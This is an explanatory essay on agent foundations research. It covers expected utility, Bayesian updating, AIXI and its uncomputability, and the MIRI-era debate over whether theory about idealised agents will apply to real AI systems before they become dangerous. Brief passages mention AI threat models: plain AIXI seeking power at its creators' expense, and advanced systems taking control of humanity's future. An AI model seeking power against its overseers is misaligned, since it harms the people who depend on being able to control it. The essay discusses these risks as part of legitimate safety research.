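# Will AI systems come close to idealised agents before they become an existential danger?

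## What is an idealised agent, and why does it matter when AI systems come to resemble one?

An idealised agent is a mathematical model of something that reasons and chooses as well as its definition allows, usually with unlimited time and memory. Economists and game theorists commonly model people and firms this way. AI safety researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people want without catastrophic accidents, study the same models to learn about future systems before anyone builds them. Nobody knows what design the most capable future systems will have. But if they are good at reasoning and choosing, they may have much in common with an agent that does both perfectly, and researchers could then use theorems about the perfect agent to learn something about the real ones. This research is called agent foundations, and an older name for much of it is "highly reliable agent designs".

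The problem with this hope is that AI systems could become able to do irreversible harm to humanity while their reasoning is still far from any ideal. The mathematics would then describe agents that do not exist yet, rather than the systems people need help with. How serious this problem is depends on what the ideal is and what it would mean for a real system to be near it.

### The expected utility maximiser

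The plainest ideal is the expected utility maximiser. It has a probability for each outcome $\omega$ that might follow an action $a$, and a utility function $u$, which attaches a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it. For every available action it computes

$$EU(a)=\sum_{\omega}P(\omega\mid a)\,u(\omega)$$

and it takes the action with the highest total. A one-in-ten chance of something worth 50 therefore counts the same as a certain 5.

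The usual defence of this seemingly strong assumption is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states it for preferences between lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities. Suppose an agent can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences never run in a circle. Suppose also that small enough changes in the probabilities never reverse a preference, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. Such an agent chooses exactly as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function. Its choices determine that function except for its zero point and unit.

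The "as if" in the theorem refers to the pattern of an agent's choices, which an agent could fit without holding a utility number anywhere inside it. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales examines an argument that advanced AI will fit this pattern because otherwise somebody could lead it through a series of trades to a sure loss (a "money pump").

An agent that chooses by probabilities also needs a way to revise them. Bayesian updating is the standard rule. The agent begins with a prior weight $P(h)$ on each hypothesis $h$ about the world. When it observes $e$, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to $e$, and rescales so that the weights again add up to one:

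$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{P(h)\,P(e\mid h)}{\sum_{h'}P(h')\,P(e\mid h')}$$

Bayes' rule shifts weight from hypotheses under which the observation was less likely to those under which it was more likely. It does not specify the prior weights or which hypotheses to include.

### Solomonoff's prediction and AIXI

Ray Solomonoff proposed an answer to both in 1964. His hypotheses are all the computer programs that could have produced the data. A program that is $\ell$ bits long gets a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs, which stand for simpler explanations, count for more. The predictor, known as Solomonoff induction, keeps every program that agrees with the data so far and takes a weighted average of their predictions about what comes next. Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that these predictions converge rapidly on the true probabilities, provided that some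 computable process generates the data.

A predictor only watches. Marcus Hutter's contribution was to give it actions and something to want. If an agent knew the true probabilities of its environment, ordinary decision theory would already tell it how to collect the most reward. It doesn't know them, so Hutter put Solomonoff's weighted mixture of programs in their place and called the resulting agent AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its rule for choosing an action in one line:

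$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Time runs in cycles, where $k$ is the current cycle and $m$ is the last one of the agent's life. In each cycle the agent takes an action $a$ and receives an observation $o$ and a numerical reward $r$. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. Each $q$ is a program that might be the environment. It takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards. The length of $q$ in bits is $\ell(q)$, and $\arg\max$ means "the action that maximises the expression that follows".

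The line is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that would have printed the whole history so far and would go on to print a particular future. The result is that future's (unnormalised) probability. The square bracket is the total reward in that future. The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ signs then work backwards from the end of the agent's life to now, taking the best action wherever the agent has a choice and averaging over the environment's possible responses. A chess program looks ahead in much the same way, except that it uses the opponent's strongest reply where AIXI takes an average.

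For example, suppose the agent considers only two hypotheses, $H_3$, which is 3 bits long, and $H_5$, which is 5 bits long. Their prior weights are $2^{-3}=1/8$ and $2^{-5}=1/32$, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling to sum to 1. Action A yields 1 if $H_3$ is true, action B yields 3 if $H_5$ is true, and each yields nothing otherwise. The expected value is $0.8\times1=0.8$ for A and $0.2\times3=0.6$ for B, so the agent takes A.

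Now let it see something first, an observation to which $H_3$ gave probability 0.5 and $H_5$ gave probability 1. The products are 0.4 and 0.2, which rescale to 2/3 and 1/3. A is now worth 2/3 and B is worth 1, so the agent switches to B, although it still thinks $H_3$ twice as likely to be true. (In the formula each program is deterministic, so it either reproduces the history or drops out. A hypothesis that gives an event probability 0.5 amounts to a bundle of programs, half of whose weight drops out when the event occurs.)

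The same example shows why the maximising and the averaging have to alternate. Before looking, the agent expects this observation with probability $0.8\times0.5+0.2\times1=0.6$. If it comes, the agent will choose B, worth 1. If it doesn't come, $H_5$ is refuted, and A is worth 1 for certain. So an agent that can look before it acts expects 1, against 0.8 for acting at once, and it would give up as much as 0.2 of reward for the chance to look. AIXI therefore explores without a separate instinct of curiosity, when it calculates that the information will add more to its expected reward than it gives up to get it.

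AIXI is the best agent in the sense that no other agent collects more expected reward on average across all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. A specialist can still beat it in a given environment. AIXI is also an expected utility maximiser whose utility is the sum of the rewards it receives from outside. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend the model to a much wider class of utility functions, partly for safety, since plain AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it.

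### Why nobody can run it

No computer can carry out AIXI's rule, because no method can determine which programs belong in the sum. A program that has run for a long time without printing anything may be about to print its next symbol or may be stuck forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine which. Wyeth and Hutter describe a form of the same obstacle in Solomonoff's mixture, where no algorithm can separate the programs that yield proper probabilities from those that at some point stop predicting. The infinite number of programs would not by itself rule out a good approximation, which could omit the long programs because their weights are tiny.

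One can approximate AIXI by running more and more programs for longer and longer and revising the answer. The revisions eventually settle, which is what Hutter means when he calls AIXI "only limit-computable", but an observer could not know that they had. He therefore regards AIXI more as a formal definition than as an algorithm.

He also constructed a version, AIXI*tl*, that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs that are up to $l$ bits long and take at most $t$ steps, and he shows that it is more intelligent, by his formal ordering, than any other agent within the same limits. Its computation time is of the order of $t\cdot2^{l}$. For programs of up to 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, that is roughly $10^{30}$ times $t$.

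An agent that nobody can build may still be useful as a bound. Hutter calls AIXI a gold standard for practical programs to aim at. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses AIXI as an upper bound on machine intelligence, while others extrapolate upward from today's systems.

### What the ideal leaves out

Hutter deliberately ignores limits on computation in AIXI, arguing that the problem of intelligence is not trivial even without them. With enough computing power, brute force would be enough to play perfect chess, but not to drive a car or survive in the wild optimally, because nobody has precisely defined what optimal means in those cases. He proposes AIXI as a definition and leaves the question of how much computation it would need for later.

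However, this idealisation sets aside the amount of computation an agent would need, which is large. Even with the environment fully known, an agent that has ten possible actions and ten possible perceptions in each cycle faces $10^{40}$ different futures over twenty cycles. A bounded agent, one with limited time, memory and data, has to ignore nearly all of them, and is distinguished mostly by which ones it ignores. A subtler omission is uncertainty about logical consequences. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) note in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that ordinary probability theory assumes an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such an agent could never be unsure of the 50th digit of $\pi$, since the digit follows from things it already knows. A real reasoner that has not yet calculated the digit is unsure, and has to decide how to bet.

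The other big omission is that a real agent is part of its environment. AIXI's formula treats the two as separate, with only actions and perceptions passing between them. But a robot is made of the same matter as the room it stands in, and things in the room can damage or alter the computer that does its reasoning. AIXI can't represent this correctly, because its hypotheses are all computable programs and AIXI itself is not computable, so none of them describes a world with AIXI in it. Researchers call the study of agents that are part of their environment embedded agency, after work by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant.

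Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, try to remove the separation between the agent and its environment. Their agent's hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent, so it predicts its own actions as well as what it will perceive. This changes how it acts when, for example, two identical copies of an AI play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. An agent that treats its choice as independent of the rest of the world betrays its copy. The embedded agent cooperates, because it treats its choice as evidence about what its copy will choose. The theory makes real progress on representing the agent as part of its world, but it still ignores limits on computation, since it uses a prior over all computable universes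 and assumes players can model each other's modelling without end.

### Three senses of "close"

Nobody will build AIXI, so AI systems can only resemble an idealised agent to some degree. People who say that AI systems are or are not "close to ideal" often mean different things by that phrase.

A system can be close to an idealised agent in performance, behaviour or structure. Closeness in performance is how near a system's results come to the best achievable. Shane Legg and Hutter define intelligence in this spirit, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and AIXI scores highest on their formal version by construction. Closeness in behaviour, or coherence, is how nearly a system's choices fit one set of beliefs and one utility function, whether or not the results are any good. A system is close in structure if its internal workings keep a fixed utility function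 separate from the planning machinery. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) describes AIXI this way, and the separation means that one could join any goal to any planner.

A system can easily be close to an idealised agent in structure but far from it in performance. The clearest case is MC-AIXI-CTW, the most powerful approximation of AIXI that Hutter could report in 2012. It keeps a Bayesian mixture of predictive models, a technique borrowed from data compression, and searches through possible futures by sampling them, as the Go programs of the time did. Few working systems have been so close to the ideal in structure. It learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a miniature form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules, but its performance was still very far from the ideal. Hutter thought it would be sensational if a single algorithm could learn the hundreds of other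 arcade games of the 1980s. Only a few years later, neural networks that kept no list of hypotheses and did not search through possible futures were learning dozens of Atari games.

The reverse case is a lookup table that lists a perfect reply to every position in noughts and crosses. It plays the game as well as any agent could, and its choices are completely consistent, but it has no beliefs and never plans.

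An agent can also be coherent and still perform badly. Levine imagines a delivery drone whose map marks a highway as the customer's address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. Its choices are consistent, since they follow from what it wants and believes, but the result is awful. Levine is also cautious about inferring an agent's internal structure from its behaviour. A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt shows that if an agent chooses well enough across many altered versions of its environment, an approximate causal model of that environment can be recovered from its choices alone. But the theorem doesn't establish how the agent represents that model internally, or whether it does so at all.

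### Three dates

With the senses of closeness apart, one can put the timing question in terms of three dates.

The danger date is when AI systems become an existential danger, meaning they could cause human extinction or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) worries about systems that outperform the best humans at some important set of tasks, make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives, and have strategic awareness. Such systems could be far from optimal. Everitt and colleagues expect that when two agents of clearly different intelligence want incompatible things, the more intelligent one will typically get its way. That depends on how the system compares with people, and a system could be far more intelligent than people while being even further from an idealised agent such as AIXI.

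The closeness date is when AI systems are near enough to an ideal for a given use of the theory, so each use has its own date. To predict which of two options a system will pick, we need it to behave coherently, but we can ignore its internal workings. Finding and changing the system's goal is possible only if the system contains a separate goal, which may come much later or never.

The theory date is when the theory is ready. If it and the relevant closeness date both fall before the danger date, people can use the theory on the systems that matter in time. If danger comes before closeness, even a finished theory may not fit those systems. If danger comes before the theory, the theory will be too late to be much use, however well it would have fitted. The dates are not independent. The training that makes systems more capable could also make them more consistent, in which case danger and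 closeness might arrive at nearly the same time.

The question grew out of a long dispute about the work on idealised agents championed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation. Soares and Fallenstein set out MIRI's agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. It included decision theory, realistic world-models, reasoning under logical uncertainty, and the problem of how an agent can trust a successor cleverer than itself. Critics doubted that results on these topics would ever apply to the AI systems people were going to build. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) found that the dispute was scattered across private conversations and online forums, and that researchers apparently disagreed even about how the work was supposed to reduce risk.

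They sorted the case for agent foundations research into four arguments. The most modest is that the research has some value for safety. The other three all include the claim that it is the most important kind of safety research, and that aligning smarter-than-human systems (getting them to want what people want) is impossible without it. Anyone who believes this, and who expects AI to become an existential danger before the theory is ready, has a strong reason to try to delay that danger. People who don't believe it have a reason to move researchers on to the neural networks that companies are training. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), MIRI has since moved away from agent foundations because it had grown pessimistic about significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

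## How close must a real system be for theory about the ideal to apply to it?

How close a system must be to an idealised agent depends on what the theory is for. An engineer using the theory as a design needs only one system to match it, but that system must match closely on the inside. A researcher who only wants a clearer idea of what it means to plan or to have a goal may need hardly any match.

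Rice and Manheim collected four arguments for agent foundations, each corresponding to a different use of the theory: incidental utility, deconfusion, precise specification and prediction. Their paper grew out of Issa Rice's forum post *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (riceissa, 2020), which drew replies from several people on both sides of the dispute. (HRAD stands for "highly reliable agent designs".) Rice and Manheim don't sort the arguments by how close a real system must be to the ideal, but their definitions are exact enough to work this out for each one.

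### What each argument needs

The argument from incidental utility is only that the research has some value for safety. Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, gives the example that decision theory can help people understand safety failures caused by a flawed decision procedure. The system need not be close to the ideal for this to work, because the researcher is studying how it falls short. Dai has also argued that the research could do net harm by making AI more capable sooner, and gave this as a reason for abandoning decision theory.

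Deconfusion means making a muddled concept clear enough to reason about. People were once confused about infinity and electromagnetism, and MIRI's researchers think we are similarly confused about agents. They compare aligning advanced AI while still confused to flying to the Moon without having invented calculus. Deconfusion need not produce a precise or final theory. Abram Demski, one of these researchers, doesn't believe there is a true rationality or a true decision theory to find.

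Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, argued that understanding logical uncertainty helps however badly a real system handles it, because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will have some, such as uncertainty about a digit of $\pi$ that it hasn't calculated yet. On this view, a real system only has to face the same problem as the ideal agent for clearer concepts to help. That requires very little similarity in structure, but it does require some. If a neural network contains nothing that plays the part of a goal, a clearer concept of goals won't help anyone find one in it.

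Precise specification asks for more. The aim is a theory so exact that people can build an agent from the ground up and know how it reasons. Demski expects that people will be able to do this at some point. Rice and Manheim express the aim with a quantifier from logic. Let $P(x)$ mean that we can understand and predict, to our satisfaction, how the advanced AI system $x$ will act. Precise specification then needs a theory for which

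$$\exists x\,P(x)$$

or in words, there exists at least one such system. It has to be very close to the theory in structure, but its designers would create that closeness themselves instead of waiting for it to appear. Other people's systems can be as unlike the ideal as they please. However, the specified system also has to perform well enough to compete with those others, or it will do little about the danger they pose.

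Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, explained why anyone would want this much control over structure, and MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) presented her explanation as the key motivations for the research. She separates a system's top-level reasoning, which its designers understand as an algorithm, from subsystem reasoning, which the top-level process produces and the designers don't understand. In AlphaGo, the Go program, the designers understood the search through possible moves and the training method. They didn't understand how the neural network evaluated a move, so that was subsystem reasoning.

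Taylor worries that the first AI systems capable of decisive action in the world will be good at reasoning about consequences, and that ordinary AI development will put this reasoning in a subsystem, probably with a more or less random goal. A theory of good reasoning would let designers put that reasoning at the top level, where they could direct it, though they would still have to find the right objective. Soares added in reply that he would be less worried if people had to understand such reasoning before they could build a highly capable system. He thought they could build one without that understanding, so he expected that the danger date could come without any help from the theory.

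Prediction is the most demanding argument. The theory has to take any agent at all, including one that somebody trained as a black box, and yield a rough forecast of what it will do:

$$\forall x\,P(x)$$

Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who makes this argument, although some critics seem to attribute it to MIRI researchers. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, does make it. He says that he is mainly working towards such a theory and that he expects the problem to be directly solvable.

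A theory of ideal agents can predict a real system with any internal structure, provided the system behaves enough like the ideal. How close its behaviour must be depends on the choice it faces. Suppose a theorist knows what a system values and has calculated how good each action is by those values. The system chooses the action it estimates to be best, and none of its estimates is off by more than $\varepsilon$. If the best action beats every other by more than $2\varepsilon$, the system will take it, because it can underrate the best action by at most $\varepsilon$ and overrate any other by at most $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, the theorist can predict the choice between actions worth 10 and 7, but not between actions worth 10 and 9. A system can therefore be well short of ideal and still be predictable when its best option is much better than the others.

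Long sequences of choices are harder to predict. A theory that predicts each choice correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, predicts a hundred in a row correctly only 37% of the time. All of this assumes that the system has one stable set of values for the theorist to know.

| Argument | What people would use the theory for | Closeness it needs | In which systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Understanding particular failures | None | Any system that fails in the relevant way |
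| Deconfusion | Thinking more clearly about agents | Slight, in structure: the system faces the same problems and has something the concepts describe | The advanced systems people want to make safe |
| Precise specification | Building an AI system to the theory's design | High in structure, and enough in performance to compete | At least one ("there exists") |
| Prediction | Forecasting roughly what a system will do | Considerable in behaviour, none in structure | Whatever anybody builds ("for all") |

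Even people who favour this kind of research doubted the "for all" in the last row. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, replied to Rice's post that analysing arbitrary code is almost always intractable. She cited a different Rice's theorem that no general method can decide any non-trivial question about what a program computes. She would want at least some constraints on the agent's design. Rob Bensinger of MIRI didn't think anyone could have a theory that general in the critical period when human-level AI is new.

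### Precise and imprecise theories

Even if a system is close enough to the ideal in principle, people still have to apply the theory to it. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if it can support two or more further levels of abstraction or indirection, and imprecise if it can support at most one.

The idea comes from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and a critic of agent foundations, who illustrates it with software. A programmer who adds two numbers in Python can rely on getting their sum without thinking about the machine code underneath, and that code relies on logic gates. Nobody could explain a search engine by talking only about gates, but engineers can build one on top of them because each layer does almost exactly what the layer above requires. Theories about how to run a company may well help a manager run one, which is one level up, but errors would accumulate if anyone stacked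 several more layers on them.

Indirection is slightly different from abstraction. Here the levels are steps in an argument about how the research will have an effect. Shah understood MIRI's hope to be that its theory would change how people do machine learning, and that this would lead to safe advanced AI. That makes two steps, and each has to hold. His argument has three premises:

1. It is very hard to use a relatively imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it.
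2. Real advanced AI systems are two or more levels above mathematical theories of rationality.
3. Those theories will always be relatively imprecise.

If all three are true, the theories won't help people build safe AI. People could still learn interesting facts about reasoning from them, so the argument from incidental utility still holds. The argument from deconfusion is weaker than it looks, because deconfusion promises only an imprecise theory. Shah makes an exception for confusions that are directly about dangerous AI. For instance, he thinks it was important to clear up the idea that people could simply unplug such a system, because that concept is only one level away from the system itself. He defends his own field's imprecise ideas about machine learning safety in the same way.

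*Something like realism about rationality*, a page of notes on Issa Rice's wiki, includes a possible fourth premise, that even a precise theory may be difficult to apply two levels up if engineers built the AI system without using it. If true, this alone would defeat the prediction argument. But it wouldn't affect precise specification, where engineers do use the theory.

Demski agreed with Shah that much of their disagreement depended on whether there is a theory of rationality precise enough to build such hierarchies on. Shah guessed that there isn't one, and Demski guessed that there is. Demski pointed to kin selection, the biological theory of why animals make sacrifices for their relatives, which is built on the rather messy concept of fitness.

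He also questioned whether people need an accurate model of a system to be confident that it is safe. Computer security experts don't usually have an exact model of the attacker. They look for an argument that depends on few assumptions, each very likely. Shah replied that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build. If that system is several levels away from an imprecise theory, it is hard even to state the assumptions, and nearly impossible to be very confident in them.

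Manheim co-wrote the paper, but he had earlier objected to this definition of a precise theory in a comment on Rice's post. He argued that every abstraction loses something, so a good theory is one that lets people calculate how much they lose at each level, however many levels there are. Transistors sometimes fail, for example, but computers still work because engineers have allowed for those failures in the layers above. Economists know that people aren't rational agents, but they can begin to say how wrong that model is and still use it to analyse a whole economy. He thinks behavioural economics is partly useless for this purpose because nobody can quantify how its errors add up.

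Asking how close a real system must be for the theory to apply seems better than asking whether it will come close to the ideal. The system can be quite far from an idealised agent, provided that somebody can bound the difference and show that the conclusion still holds. Shah would be surprised if a mathematical theory of agents embedded in their environment ever came with bounds tight enough to be useful. He noted that theories of why deep learning generalises to new data also lack such bounds, except in special cases that leave out its main successes. That is decent evidence for his third premise, but the premise is a forecast about mathematics that nobody has done yet, and Shah held his conclusions with weak confidence.

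Shah and Demski also disagreed about timing. Shah listed three things he thought MIRI's researchers must believe: that people can learn more about ideal agents, that this will let them build AI systems they understand better, and that they will do so soon enough to affect real systems. He agreed with the first, agreed somewhat with the second, and rejected the third. Demski thought it quite possible that people would make AI more capable "blindly", with a lot of computing power and little understanding. He still favoured the theory because he thought nobody could align such systems with high confidence without it.

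### Wentworth's comparison with statistical mechanics

Wentworth's hope for prediction relies on a different relation between theory and system. In a clarification that Rice and Manheim reprint, he compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of matter in bulk from that of its particles. Statistical mechanics adds nothing logically to quantum mechanics, from which a physicist could in principle calculate everything, but in practice people can't predict much of interest from quantum mechanics alone. Similarly, somebody with the complete code and weights of a neural network could in principle calculate each of its outputs, but they lack a theory that lets them say something useful about the network without doing so.

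The comparison with gases suggests that a theory can apply to a messy system without describing its parts. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas in a container without tracking individual molecules. The simplest version of the theory treats molecules as points that exert no forces on each other at a distance. Real molecules aren't like that, but the predictions are very good at ordinary pressures. Physicists also know that the predictions get worse at high pressure and near the temperature where the gas condenses, and they can calculate corrections.

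For AI, Wentworth's comparison describes what a successful theory would look like more than it gives a reason to expect one. Physicists could measure temperature and pressure, which sum up enormous numbers of particles. It's not clear that an AI system has a "goal" or a "degree of agency" that sums up its workings in the same way. Nor does anyone have an equivalent of the corrections for real gases, which we could use to estimate how wrong the ideal model is for a system a given distance from it. Wentworth warned that prediction wasn't necessarily the main use he intended for the theory.

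### "Realism about rationality"

Whether to expect such summary quantities depends partly on what kind of thing intelligence is. In September 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, used the name "realism about rationality" for a way of thinking that he believed lay behind agent foundations. He compared intelligence with two useful concepts, momentum and biological fitness. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation and prove things about it, but biologists can't write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its more basic traits. A full account would have to describe the whole organism and its environment.

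A realist about rationality, in Ngo's sense, thinks that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Realists tend to find it natural to think that there is an ideal decision theory, or that contradictory preferences are very bad even when they do no clear harm. Ngo was sceptical, mainly because human and animal intelligence and neural networks are all messy. He said that his essay was meant to explain his position more than to justify it.

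Kosoy thought the comparison was wrong about biology. Biologists do use mathematical models of evolution to learn what can happen in general, even though any particular organism is hopelessly complicated. She expects a theory of intelligence to do for AI engineering roughly what complexity theory does for algorithm design. Programmers can't get the best algorithm from complexity theory, but they can learn from it that some problems are only solvable for small inputs or in special cases.

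A reply to Kosoy gave the example of matrix multiplication. The textbook method for multiplying two $n\times n$ matrices takes on the order of $n^3$ steps. A more complicated method takes about $n^{2.8}$, and methods that take about $n^{2.4}$ are far more complicated still. If intelligence is like this, more capable systems may be harder to describe than less capable ones, even as their performance gets closer to the best possible. Kosoy answered that there should still be a theory of how intelligence depends on the complexity of the algorithm and the amount of computation. Such a theory would be valuable, but it would be about what is achievable and wouldn't describe any particular system.

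Demski objected that Ngo had found the wrong point of disagreement. He leaned towards "rationality is like fitness", but didn't think much depended on that. Fitness is a messy concept, yet biologists would be much worse off without the theory of evolution. He compared MIRI to somebody telling biologists that they should want to invent that theory, because animals have so many similarities to explain. Shah replied that it may be fascinating to understand what makes animals fit, but somebody who wants to know how an antidepressant works should study what happens when an animal takes one.

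Ngo then restated his position, and by 2020 he considered the restatement better than the essay. He now described the core disagreement as being about how much we can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AI systems that people are worried about. He accepted that MIRI was trying to find out what intelligence is, and that this could be worthwhile, but he doubted that studying perfect reasoners was the way to do it. Einstein learned a lot by imagining what happens near the speed of light, but it is much less obvious that anyone would have discovered evolution by imagining an organism with infinitely many children. Perfect fitness doesn't seem to be a meaningful concept, and perfect rationality might not be one either.

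This is a much better objection than the original, because it would hold even if intelligence had a simple theory. It bears most directly on AIXI, which is a limit of this kind. Demski partly agreed, saying that research on agent foundations may have put too much emphasis on the limit. But he pointed out that MIRI had inherited the idea of perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and had been trying to make it apply to real reasoners, for example with a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Ngo replied that if the starting point is incoherent, trying to make it more realistic won't achieve much.

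Ngo didn't reject theory altogether. In his comment on Rice's post, he said he was very excited about deconfusion but wanted it to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic. Later, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, an interview with Daniel Filan, he called general intelligence a "pre-paradigmatic concept" that people roughly understand. He hoped for a more precise concept in time, and noted that the industrial revolution began before anybody had a precise concept of energy. That example is a little alarming, because it suggests that powerful AI could also arrive before the theory needed to understand it.

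### Would the axioms carry over to practical systems?

Daniel Dewey led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, which had given MIRI a grant. In 2017 he wrote up his doubts about this part of MIRI's research. He took its goal to be a complete description of good reasoning, in the form of axioms that researchers choose because they are desirable in themselves. He knew of no case where anyone had used such a description to fix a problem in a real AI system or to design a system that avoided one. AIXI and Solomonoff induction were the closest examples, and they didn't seem to have been applicable to real systems.

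Dewey saw two ways in which theory about ideal agents could fail to carry over to real systems. The axioms might demand so much computation that engineers would have to approximate them, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the axioms attractive. An AIXI-like agent, for instance, explores the right amount because it weighs every hypothesis, and a program that weighs only a few may not. Alternatively, the axioms might give a true but useless description of a system. A neural network that learns to predict its inputs can perhaps be described as approximating Solomonoff induction, but that wouldn't necessarily help anyone understand how the network works or how it might fail.

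Dewey put the chance that a mature theory would significantly help researchers build aligned AI at about 20%, assuming people did little other alignment research, and at around 10% once he allowed for that other research. Much of his remaining hope came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look much like the machine learning of 2017. Since then companies have kept building their most capable systems out of neural networks, so by his reasoning the odds now look worse.

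Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test. It combines ideas that AI researchers were already using, such as a preference for simple hypotheses and a search through possible futures, and the combination adds little for somebody who knows the parts. He pointed instead to Claude Shannon's theory of information, Turing's theory of computation and Bayesian probability. People who design machine learning systems often justify their designs with Bayesian arguments, even though the systems don't do exact Bayesian updating. Soares expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way.

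Dewey asked whether engineers could apply a complete set of axioms to a working system. Soares replied that he only wanted principles that help engineers choose the right tools and see whether they are making progress. Such principles can help even when a system is far from ideal. Soares wasn't sure whether he and Dewey disagreed about this or had misunderstood each other. But this more modest aim makes it harder to argue that alignment is impossible without the theory. Principles that improve engineers' judgement are valuable, but engineers might get by with other sources of good judgement.

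Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, preferred to start from the AI systems people could already foresee. Taylor, who tried to set out the intuitions on each side, attributed to him the view that the details of good reasoning may be "messy", as hard to formalise as biology. One piece of evidence for this is that AI researchers have often programmed in an idealised version of how people do something, and this hasn't always led to the most capable systems. Deep learning did better by letting systems learn their own rules.

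On MIRI's side, Taylor gave the example of minimax, the rule of choosing the move that leaves you best off against your opponent's strongest reply. Minimax idealises something people do when they play games, and anyone can understand why a program that approximates it makes a given move. Christiano's evidence suggests that such programs will usually lose to programs whose moves nobody can understand in this way. If so, keeping a system's structure close to the ideal will make it perform worse, and it will be hard to build a competitive system by specifying it precisely.

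Christiano's alternative was to find a method for turning whatever AI technology turns out to be powerful into an equally powerful aligned version. Taylor remarked that this could be far harder than finding a single good AI system. So a researcher who gives up on idealised agents still has to cover designs that nobody has seen yet, although Christiano could at least test his ideas on the learning systems of the time.

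Kosoy's reply to Rice's post outlines three plans that together offer a middle ground between a perfect match and none. Plan A is a practical algorithm with a proof that it is aligned, or with evidence about as solid as cryptographers have for the security of their codes. In Plan B, researchers prove that an algorithm too slow to use is aligned, then argue informally that the practical algorithm is as well aligned. Her analogy is Q-learning, a method of learning from rewards that provably converges on the best behaviour under certain conditions. Deep Q-learning is a practical version that uses a neural network, and its designers modelled it on the original although they had no such proof for it. Plan C requires only rigorous models of every way alignment could fail and informal reasons to think that the practical algorithm avoids those failures.

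Closeness to an ideal matters most for Plan B, because its safety depends on the resemblance between the two algorithms. Kosoy thought a sane civilisation would wait for Plan A before building human-level AI. In our actual civilisation, she wrote, people should use the best plan that is ready by the time competing projects become too dangerous to ignore.

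## What has theory about ideal agents told us about systems far from the ideal?

People who study ideal agents often defend their work with an example from chess. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, explained in 1950 how a computer could play a perfect game. No computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997. If his explanation helped engineers build the chess programs that came in between, then a theory of perfect play was useful for building programs that were far from perfect.

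### Chess on a computer the size of Jupiter

In a 2015 post on MIRI's approach, Soares suggests asking of any problem in AI whether people could solve it with a computer the size of Jupiter. If they couldn't, he argues, they don't yet understand what the program has to do and aren't ready to write a practical version. His example is Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in 1836 that a famous chess-playing machine must have a person hidden inside it. Poe was right about that machine, but he also argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the previous one. Poe didn't have the idea of searching through a tree of possible moves.

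Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described that search. The rules force every game to end eventually, so a machine could in principle list every way a game might continue and work backwards from the endings to find the best move now. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in each position and a game of 40 moves a side, which gives around $10^{120}$ possible games. At one game per microsecond, he wrote, the machine would need over $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. (His figures actually imply about $10^{106}$.)

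Shannon covered all this in a few paragraphs. Most of his paper is about how to play decently with a real computer. His simplest program looks a few moves ahead and then estimates how good each resulting position is, mainly by counting pieces, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook and so on. It assumes that each player will choose the best move for them according to these estimates. Even this program would need about a billion evaluations to look three moves ahead for each side, or over 16 minutes per move, and it would still play badly. He therefore wanted it to follow exchanges of pieces until the position was quiet, and to ignore pointless moves. In one experiment he cites, a chess master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move.

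Engineers had to add much more. *Unbounded analysis*, a page on the LessWrong forum's wiki that gives a fuller version of MIRI's argument, mentions alpha-beta pruning, a way of skipping lines of play that cannot change the final choice. Deep Blue, which won in 1997, also had a chip designed for chess, many processors searching in parallel, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) list all four among the reasons for its success.

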